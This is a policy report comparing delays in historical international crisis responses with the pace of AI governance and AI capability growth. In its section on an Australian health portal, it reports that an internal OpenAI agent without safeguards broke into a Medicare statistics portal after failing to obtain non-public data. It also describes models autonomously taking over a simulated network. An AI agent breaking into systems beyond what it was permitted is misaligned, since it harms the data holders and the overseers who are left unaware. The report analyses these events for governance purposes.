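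A binding Security Council decision is the fastest route, but it depends on political conditions that rarely exist. Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID-19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, note that the Council did not declare COVID-19 a threat to international peace until 1 July 2020, five months after WHO declared an emergency. Kreuder-Sonnen quotes a Colombian diplomat who sat on the Council in 2001 and recalled the mood when it adopted resolution 1373: "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

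### Harm across borders

Whether a crisis caused harm across borders is a poor predictor of how quickly institutions responded. COVID-19 harmed every country, and both responses to it took more than four years to adopt. The Torrey Canyon's oil reached two countries, and MARPOL took even longer. The September 11 attacks, which took place in one country but killed people of many nationalities, led to the fastest response in the table. Iraq's secret programme had not harmed anyone abroad, and the ozone hole was over an almost uninhabited continent.

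Governments seem to respond as much to the harm they expect next as to the harm already done. After September 11, any country with an airport could imagine a similar attack. Expected harm may help explain why governments act at all, as the comparison of Chernobyl with Three Mile Island suggests, but it doesn't explain why some responses were faster than others.

### Few parties

Some evidence suggests that small groups are faster. The test ban, negotiated by three governments, and the oil treaty, with 17 founding members, were both relatively quick, and Moser and Rose found that trade talks take longer when more countries participate. But experts from 62 countries finished the Chernobyl conventions in under four weeks, and the final Basel III package was slow even though it came from a committee with 27 member jurisdictions.

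It seems to matter more whether reluctant governments can hold up the others. France opposed the plan for an energy agency, but OECD rules allowed a member to abstain without blocking a decision. France, Finland and Greece abstained, the others went ahead, and France joined in 1992. The Chernobyl conventions could also take effect without most of the countries that had negotiated them. The IAEA's Board has only 35 members, but it wanted a consensus on inspections and took six years to reach one.

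### Support from a powerful state

Several of the fast responses had a powerful sponsor. The United States promoted the oil treaty and resolution 1373, and the Soviet Union supported the Chernobyl conventions. A study of hiring suggests this is part of a wider pattern. In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Liu used 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024 to track how their staff's work changed as climate change and AI became more prominent. Organizations took on a new issue only when their most influential member state treated it as a priority, and they cut back when that state lost interest. For example, organizations dominated by the United States paid less attention to climate change after Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

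Job advertisements show what an organization is preparing to work on, but preparation is still far from a binding rule. Having a sponsor does not guarantee a fast response either. The United States wanted the IAEA's Board to adopt the inspection protocol in June 1996, but the other members took another eleven months to agree.

### What larger studies find

Historical cases can show how a response came about, but not how typical it was. A few studies use larger samples, though they measure organizations' activities, money and survival instead of the time it takes to create an obligation.

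Debre and Dijkstra examined how 75 international organizations reacted to COVID-19 between March and June 2020. Of these, 22 did nothing or only issued statements, 35 used the tools they already had, and 18 took on new tasks or created new tools. As might be expected, the first group included the International Whaling Commission, but it also included some economic organizations whose members the pandemic had hit hard.

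Staff size was one of the best predictors. An organization with ten times as many staff was 1.6 times as likely to respond in some way. Organizations with a broad mandate also did more than specialized ones. The number of member states made no significant difference, nor did having both China and the United States as members. The overall measures of formal authority were not significant either, although there was weak evidence that letting an organization's own bodies propose policies helped.

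This suggests that an existing organization helps when it has enough people to do extra work, which is a more precise version of the first explanation. But Debre and Dijkstra judged the responses from the organizations' websites, and a large secretariat may simply be better at publicizing what it does. Their study also stops after four months, before WHO's members began to negotiate new rules.

Budget growth seems to weaken just as the slow work of application begins. *Good Crises Wasted*, a 2026 conference paper by Heerma van Voss and Lenz, tracked the budgets and staff of three global organizations from their founding after the Second World War until 2020, and matched them with crises in health, finance and nuclear safety. After a crisis, core budgets and staff grew more slowly. The effect was strongest three to five years later, when annual budget growth was one to two percentage points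 lower.

Heerma van Voss and Lenz also studied wealthy countries' payments to WHO between 1990 and 2020. Countries that suffered a severe epidemic gave much more, but the increase faded after about two years. The extra money came as voluntary contributions for purposes the countries chose. The researchers conclude that governments want solutions after a crisis but resist giving organizations unrestricted funding.

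ICAO's audits followed a similar course. They were first funded by voluntary pledges, and a few years later the regular budget could not fully cover them. However, three organizations are a small sample, and slower growth is not a cut.

International organizations usually survive crises, and crises may help them last. *Economic Crises and the Survival of International Organizations* (2024) covers 448 organizations between 1970 and 2014, of which 73 ceased to function. An organization whose members had no economic crises had an estimated 86% chance of lasting sixty years, compared with 97% if its members had six or seven crises a year between them. The effect was strongest for organizations that deal with economic matters. It was not statistically significant for global organizations, but only four of those ceased to function, which is too few to estimate the effect reliably. Survival is also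 a weak measure of responsiveness, since an organization can survive for decades without producing a new rule.

### When organizations act before they have permission

Adoption lags can make a response look slower than it was, because organizations sometimes act first and get the legal power to do so later. For example, WHO issued travel warnings during SARS two years before its members adopted rules that clearly allowed them.

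Kreuder-Sonnen studied three organizations that stretched their powers in an emergency: the Security Council after September 11, WHO during SARS, and the European Union during the euro crisis. All three kept at least some of the new powers. The Security Council used resolution 1373 as a precedent for similar worldwide rules in 2004, 2014 and 2017. WHO's members wrote its emergency role into the 2005 health regulations, which Kreuder-Sonnen attributes largely to the precedent set during SARS. WHO had already proposed emergency recommendations by 2002, so the precedent probably did more to win approval for the idea than to create it.

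Other emergency powers did not last. Kreuder-Sonnen's E-International Relations article *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, which summarizes a later book, gives two examples. The Security Council had put terrorism suspects on a sanctions list without any way to appeal. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU measures that applied the list, and the Security Council later accepted limits on its power. WHO also lost some authority after critics accused it of overreacting to the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

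Kreuder-Sonnen argues that emergency powers survive if their supporters can convince others that the measures are proportionate. This is easier when the danger still seems serious and the measures do not violate individuals' rights. The explanation fits the two Security Council cases well, since the same powerful states wanted to keep both powers and succeeded with only one. But it is based on only a few cases, and it is hard to measure how convincing an argument was without looking at which side won.

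### Crises that produced no new obligation

All six cases in the table led to at least one new international text, which is largely why people still cite them. A list of reforms leaves out the crises after which governments agreed on nothing. *From the bottom up*, a study of how international organizations' frontline staff handle crises, notes that "not all crises will lead to change".

In the WannaCry attack, for example, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom began to spread around the world on 12 May 2017. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had exploited for spying. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many users had not installed it. In December 2017 the United States and Britain blamed North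 Korea.

The harm from WannaCry crossed more borders than Chernobyl's fallout did, but governments adopted no worldwide obligation that they presented as a response. They did not agree, for instance, to report software flaws to manufacturers or to keep hospital computers up to date. The month after the attack, a UN group of experts on cybersecurity failed to agree on a report. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, but it is a stretch to call it a response to WannaCry, because it grew out of a Russian initiative and is mainly about criminal law and police cooperation. Counting it would give an adoption lag of more than seven and a half years.

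Leaving out crises that led to no new obligations makes the typical delay look too short. Suppose five of nine crises lead to new obligations, after one, two, three, four and five years, and the other four lead to none. The median delay is three years for the five successes but five years for all nine crises, because the other four have already gone more than five years without an obligation. If a tenth crisis also led to nothing, only half of the ten would have produced an obligation.

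The study of organizations' survival handles this in the standard way, by counting an organization that still existed in 2014 as having lasted at least until then. WannaCry could likewise count as a crisis with an adoption lag of more than nine years so far.

The missing cases also make it harder to identify causes. Every response in the table involved an existing organization, so the table cannot show whether having one makes a response more likely. The WannaCry case suggests that it might, since no worldwide body had the authority to set rules for software security. But the IAEA existed at the time of Three Mile Island, as did WHO when Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, and neither crisis led to a new treaty.

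The Option Space usefully includes both of these failures in its comparison. It concludes that a crisis is more likely to lead to an agreement if five conditions hold: a capable organization exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a solution is ready. A clear cause does not explain speed, because the response to the Torrey Canyon spill was slow even though nobody doubted where the oil came from. It is hard to test whether governments' interests aligned, since the best evidence is often that they reached an agreement.

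People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. The Option Space says that SARS did not lead to a binding agreement, but the revised health regulations bind almost every country. Three Mile Island led to no treaty, but according to the newsletter, the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body within nine months, and that body became the model for a worldwide association of plant operators after Chernobyl. A fairer sample would require choosing crises by deaths or economic damage, and defining what counts as a response, before looking at what governments did next.

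## International responses to AI since 2022

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, no worldwide treaty limits what AI developers may build or requires them to report accidents. Governments have adopted one treaty on AI and human rights, but it has not taken effect. Otherwise, they have issued declarations, set up advisory bodies and promised further talks. The binding rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, come mainly from the European Union and a few US states.

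### Choosing a starting point

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release is a convenient starting point for measuring response times, but it is a weak example of a shock because it revealed what AI could do and was not a disaster. The 1985 paper on the ozone hole also reported a discovery, but of damage that was already happening.

Some of the responses had begun before ChatGPT was released. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act 19 months earlier, in April 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, had been studying a possible AI convention since 2019.

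There have been many smaller AI incidents, but no single incident has prompted governments to negotiate as Chernobyl did. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) reports that documented AI incidents worldwide rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the rise probably reflects greater press attention.

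### The record so far

| Step | Date | Time since ChatGPT | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 11 months | None |
| The Council of Europe adopts its AI convention | 17 May 2024 | 1 year 5½ months | For states that ratify, once it is in force |
| The UN creates a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | August 2025 | about 2 years 9 months | None |
| The first Global Dialogue meets | 6–7 July 2026 | 3 years 7 months | None |
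| 29 states sign a treaty founding an AI organization in Shanghai | 16 July 2026 | 3 years 7½ months | None on AI developers |
| The United States and China agree on a channel for AI incidents | 26 September 2026 | almost 3 years 10 months | A political promise by two states |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | 3 years 11 months | Voluntary promises by six states and ten companies |
| The UN Secretary-General asks for a global framework within a year | 23 November 2026 | almost 4 years | None |

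At Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious harm. The declaration required nothing of them, but several governments then founded institutes to test AI models. Governments later put less emphasis on safety. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that within two years the British and American institutes had been renamed, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its name. Many attendees described that summit as closer to a trade show.

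The Council of Europe's convention is the only text in the table that would create general legal duties about AI. Its parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duties fall mainly on public authorities, and each party may choose how to deal with companies. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its own AI Act.

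By late October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. None of the EU's 27 states has signed separately, so those three would probably come from the 15 other Council of Europe members that have signed. Irish Tech News reports that the convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified in December 2026, it could not have taken effect before 1 April 2027. Counted from ChatGPT's release, the convention's adoption lag is about a year and a half, its force lag is therefore at least four years and four months, and its application lag has no end date yet.

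### What the UN bodies did in 2026

The UN designed its two new bodies to inform and discuss. The scientific panel has 40 experts from all regions, who serve independently of governments and companies. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" and was outpacing governments' ability to adapt.

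Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. GDN Online reported that the meeting was not intended to produce a treaty. Much of the co-chairs' summary, described in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), concerns gaps between rich and poor countries in computing power, data and skills. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

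China founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which began with 29 signatories, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). At least seven more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) describes the organization's focus as inclusive AI development and contrasts this with American controls on exports of advanced chips. The founding treaty creates a place to cooperate but does not limit frontier models.

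The September 2026 agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi may matter more, because most frontier developers are in their two countries. In announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange due in November. The American text uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". The sentences announcing the channel do not define an incident or set a deadline for one side to tell the other.

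Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call alongside companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

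Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A Secretary-General cannot require governments to do any of this. If they met the deadline, the adoption lag, counted from ChatGPT's release, would be about five years, and the framework might not be binding.

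### The breach of an Australian health portal

An incident in June 2026 is a better starting point because it involved an actual intrusion across a border. OpenAI had asked one of its internal AI agents, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to obtain non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

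| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | by 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 days |
| The agency's staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 days |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 days |
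| The prime minister makes it public | 24 September | 97 days |
| The government accepts 18 recommendations | 10 November | 144 days |

The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nearly two thirds of those 144 days had passed. OpenAI found the breach only by searching the records of billions of past agent runs, and then took four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. It wrote to an address for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The agency took several more days to confirm the flaw and report it upwards.

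Counting from the day the public found out would make the Australian response look very quick, at 47 days. Some older cases have the same problem. China, for example, took roughly as long to tell WHO about SARS as OpenAI took to tell Australia. A radiation cloud set off alarms in Sweden within two days, but a computer intrusion may leave no sign visible to outsiders.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Albanese described the incident in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

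Australia plans an AI safety regulator and legislation in 2027. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review but did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is weaker than the mandatory reporting announced in headlines.

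The breach had led to no new international obligation by early December, five and a half months later. The Chernobyl conventions were ready five months after the accident. The US–China channel, the Paris Call and Guterres's request all dealt with incidents and came within nine weeks of the disclosure, but it is hard to show that the breach caused any of them. The American and Chinese leaders announced their channel only two days after Albanese spoke, which is too soon for the breach to have been the main reason.

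### Regional and state laws

| Law | Duties on frontier developers begin | Time since ChatGPT | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | 2 years 8 months | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 3 years 1 month | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 4 years 1 month | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
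| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | 4 years 1 month | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force more than three years later, on 1 August 2024. ChatGPT was released partway through this process, when the draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that the act almost failed because AI had turned from a technical matter of consumer regulation into one for heads of government, who had little reason to respect earlier compromises.

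The Act's bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking the model rules until August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices would move from August 2027 to August 2028. The job-screening rules could then take effect more than six and a half years after the Act was first proposed.

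American states moved faster and passed narrower laws. Governor Newsom signed California's law in September 2025, and it took effect three months later. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

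These laws partly substitute for a treaty, because several leading developers are based in California and most want customers in Europe. Oil tankers are an encouraging precedent, since American and European rules pushed the whole industry towards double hulls. But unlike a tanker's hull, software can change from one country to the next. In December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of sexualized images of real people an hour, including images of minors. Regulators reacted within days. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain and France investigated, and California sent a cease-and-desist letter. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) reports that xAI then blocked such images only where they were illegal.

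A duty to test a model before release tends to affect other countries too, because the company usually trains the model once for every market. Reporting duties have less effect abroad. California's law was already in force when the agent broke into the Medicare portal, but it mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Reports under the law go to a state office, and it gave Australia no right to be informed. These laws also do not cover a Chinese developer that does no business in Europe or the states concerned, and a later legislature can repeal them without consulting anyone abroad.

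### Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA

Six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international agency in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) to oversee AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency would be able to inspect a project's systems, restrict how the developer used them and require audits. Altman returned to the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying the world "urgently" needed something like the IAEA.

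Just Security supports the aim but warns against waiting for the "decade-long ratification arc" that created the IAEA. In fact, ratification took nine months. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and governments adopted its statute in October 1956, which took effect in July 1957. The whole process took about twelve years only if counted from the bombing of Hiroshima. Founding the agency did not settle what it could inspect, though, and more than thirty years later Iraq was still able to hide a weapons programme next to buildings that inspectors visited.

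An AI agency would find it harder than the IAEA does to decide what to count. Nuclear material is physical and scarce, whereas anyone with access to a trained model can copy it in hours. Inspectors could count the specialized chips that training requires, or examine the models themselves. Leicht doubts that either great power would allow this, because it would expose confidential models and training methods that both increasingly treat as strategic assets. Managed access under the IAEA's protocol partly answers this objection, but nobody has shown that it would satisfy two governments that suspect each other of stealing AI technology.

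As a first step, Just Security proposes a network of the existing national AI institutes, including China's, whose members would have to share data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours. In parallel, it proposes that major economies sign agreements to notify each other of AI incidents. It expects these agreements could be working within months, without a new treaty body. That timeline is plausible because governments quickly agreed to a similar early-warning duty after Chernobyl. But neither arrangement would have helped much with the Medicare breach, because OpenAI knew of it before any government did. Both would also need national laws requiring companies to report incidents.

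### Why the international record is thin

Rivalry between the United States and China is the most common explanation. Leicht argues that the United States wants almost nothing from other countries on AI regulation, that American suspicion would deter others from joining a Chinese initiative, and that smaller powers have no leverage over either country. Events have partly supported this argument. The two governments made a bilateral deal, the kind of bargain Leicht thought still possible, and the United States stayed out of the Paris Call. In September 2026, Trump brought together AI executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). However, at least 36 countries have signed up to the Chinese-led organization, more than Leicht's argument would suggest. Rivalry also did not stop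 the Soviet Union and the United States from agreeing on a hotline, a test ban and the Chernobyl conventions.

Governments also disagree about what the danger is. Those at Bletchley worried about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, while many delegations in Geneva were more concerned about being left behind. Chesterman contrasts AI with climate change, where scientists broadly agree but action is still difficult. Some AI executives want a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Chesterman adds that a few firms, rather than states, decide what to build and when to release it, so even governments that agreed with each other would depend on the firms' expertise.

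The lack of an international AI agency is an obstacle, more because of the legal powers an agency would have than because of its staff. ICAO's Council could tighten airport security within three months of September 11 because states had already given it the power to set standards. No international body has that power over frontier AI, so a new duty has to come from a treaty, national law or a Security Council decision, which either the United States or China could veto. Chesterman, who was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI at the time, writes that when governments discussed the UN's role at a summit in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

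UN officials reply that the groundwork is under way. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, calls the panel and the Dialogue "building blocks of a new architecture" in Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. The ozone convention of 1985 lends this view some support, since it also began with research and monitoring, and binding cuts followed two and a half years later. Chesterman sees signs that worries about AI and cybersecurity were changing attitudes in mid-2026.

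But that convention gave the UN Environment Programme the power to start talks on a protocol, and the Dialogue has no such mandate. The guidelines that helped most after Chernobyl already listed what a government should report and when, whereas the UN's AI bodies have so far produced an assessment of the science and a summary of a discussion. The Dialogue's second session, in May 2027, falls halfway through the year that Guterres gave governments and would be an obvious place to start a similar list for AI.

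## Historical delays compared with the pace of AI

If recent trends continue, by the time the UN's Global Dialogue meets again in May 2027, a given level of AI performance will cost between a quarter and a third of what it did when Guterres asked for a global framework.

At that pace, AI would change noticeably in the five months that governments took to adopt the Chernobyl conventions, and enormously in the 27 months between Lehman's collapse and Basel III. Some forecasters expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. Institutions would have to match their fastest historical responses to produce an agreed text by then. They could still act in time if serious harm comes later than the abilities that make it possible, or if a few governments act before the rest.

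### How fast AI is improving

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Progress sped up with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability had improved by about 6 points a year.

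The gap between two well-known models gives a sense of the index's scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 when it came out in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 14 points a year, a 24-point gain takes less than 21 months.

Progress may have sped up again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, when the trend pointed to about 168. Part of the gap probably comes from a change in how the index is calculated, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to 4 November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 166 in September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its score rose to 169 after the change.

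METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found more direct evidence of a speed-up. With access to Anthropic's internal data, it estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The findings also cover only one company.

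The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded. The test was in some respects easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network, the models ran without their safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access. But the institute had not planted a way in, and the models did original security research to find one.

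Prices have changed even faster than scores. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In a summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) say this is four times faster than the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and six times faster than that of computing power.

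One example of falling AI prices is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The economist Alex Tabarrok puts the fall at roughly 725-fold in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). That works out at nearly 100-fold a year, much faster than the average.

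The 13-fold figure is the rate at which an existing ability gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of running the most capable models has instead been rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Governments should therefore use the index to track what the best model can do, and the price to track how many people can afford a model that used to be the best.

### What forecasters expect

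The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

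Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, also changed his view that month. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, usually understood as AI that can do all the work people do. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

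| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | About the end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
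| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The 2027 and 2040 forecasts disagree less than they appear to, because they are for different events. AI could replace AI researchers years before it replaces nurses or builders. The most comparable estimates are for AI surpassing human experts. Erdil gives this a 20% chance before 2029, while the AI Futures Project gives it a 35–65% chance before 2028. Even a 20% chance is high enough for governments to plan for.

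These forecasts have also been unstable. Before November, even the AI Futures Project author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of automated AI research before 2029. The group's main evidence for its shift to earlier dates is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. If that estimate is wrong, several of these dates could become later again.

### How much AI would change during each delay

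If costs fall 13-fold in 12 months, they fall by a factor of 13^(*m*/12) in *m* months. The capability index rises by a steady 14 points a year.

| Historical delay | Length | Fall in the cost of the same performance | Rise in the best index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution 1373 | 17 days | 11% | less than 1 point |
| Adoption of the Chernobyl conventions | 5 months | 3-fold | 6 points |
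| First mandatory airport security audit | 14 months | 20-fold | 16 points |
| Publication of Basel III | 27 months | 320-fold | 32 points |

The rise during the Basel III delay is larger than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Negotiators working at that speed would have started with one generation of AI in mind and finished when AI was clearly different.

If the cost of the network attack in the British test fell at the rate found in Roodman's tests, it would drop from $168 to about $58 after five months, $8 after 14 months and 52 cents after 27 months. This is only an illustration, because Roodman's tests did not include hacking. Almost any criminal group can already afford the attack, so a lower price might make little difference. It would matter more for a task that costs $1 million at the time of the shock. After 27 months, that task would cost about $3,000. A rule that covered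 only large companies could therefore become much too narrow by the time talks ended, even if it was sensible when they began.

### A shock on 1 January 2027

Suppose an AI disaster on 1 January 2027 led governments to negotiate. The next table shows what would happen if they repeated each historical delay exactly. The last column gives the earliest forecast date that would still be in the future when they adopted the text.

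| Historical pattern | Text adopted | In force | Most states applying it | Next forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 | 18 January 2027 | 18 January 2027 | not dated | End of 2027 (AI Futures Project) |
| Chernobyl conventions | June 2027 | July and November 2027 | cannot be dated | End of 2027 (AI Futures Project) |
| Airport security audits | October 2027 | no separate date | spring 2031 | End of 2027 (AI Futures Project) |
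| Ship and port security code | April 2028 | October 2029 | October 2029, on paper | End of 2028 (Patel) |
| Health rules after SARS | March 2029 | April 2031 | later than August 2038 | 2030 (Patel) |
| Basel III | April 2029 | none | spring 2032 | 2030 (Patel) |
| Health rules after COVID-19 | May 2031 | August 2032 | too early to date | 2040 (Erdil) |
| Pandemic Agreement | April 2032 | no date yet | no date yet | 2040 (Erdil) |
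| Stronger nuclear inspections | January 2033 | differs by state | November 2044 or later | 2040 (Erdil) |
| MARPOL | August 2033 | July 2043 | not dated | 2040 (Erdil) |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | February 2035 | June 2037 | not dated | 2040 (Erdil) |
| Final Basel III package | March 2036 | none | April 2043 | 2040 (Erdil) |

If the AI Futures Project is right, only three of the twelve patterns would produce a text before AI could replace the best AI researchers, and possibly fewer, since AI could reach that point well before December. None of the three would regulate how companies build AI. In their AI equivalents, governments could order each other to act against some misuse, promise to report accidents, or agree to inspections that would begin the following March. The nearest equivalent to safety rules for AI models is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and following its pattern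 would take until 2035.

If Patel's dates are right, governments would also have time to adopt something like the ship and port code before AI matches the best researchers, and new health or banking rules before it matches experts in every field. The health and banking rules would not reach most countries until the 2030s.

Even Erdil's forecast leaves less time than it seems to. Governments would adopt all twelve texts before 2040, but a convention like MARPOL would take effect in 2043, and most states would not apply stronger inspections or the final banking rules until 2043 or later.

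If the shock were hidden at first, every date would be later. The public learned of the Australian Medicare breach after 97 days. With a similar delay, a text that followed the Chernobyl timeline would be ready in September 2027 instead of June.

But the forecasts might not hold after such a shock. The AI Futures Project makes an explicit exception for a deliberate slowdown, and a disaster bad enough to bring governments together might well cause one. Two or three governments could halt training runs or restrict chips within days, which would give slower negotiations more time.

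### Why the trends may not continue

The price estimate is based on about three years of data. Roodman and Bye's summary mentions five years in one place, but its description of the measurements and the full report both give three. Extending the trend over the six years that the IAEA's members took to strengthen inspections would imply that AI becomes almost five million times cheaper, which is not credible. Even the 27-month projection is about three-quarters as long as the record it is based on.

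How fast costs fall also depends heavily on the task. Erol and colleagues, whom *The Price of Progress* cites, found that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. Over a period as long as the 27 months before Basel III, costs would fall about 1,300-fold at the first rate and 14-fold at the second. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found rates between 9-fold and 900-fold a year and warned that the fastest might not last.

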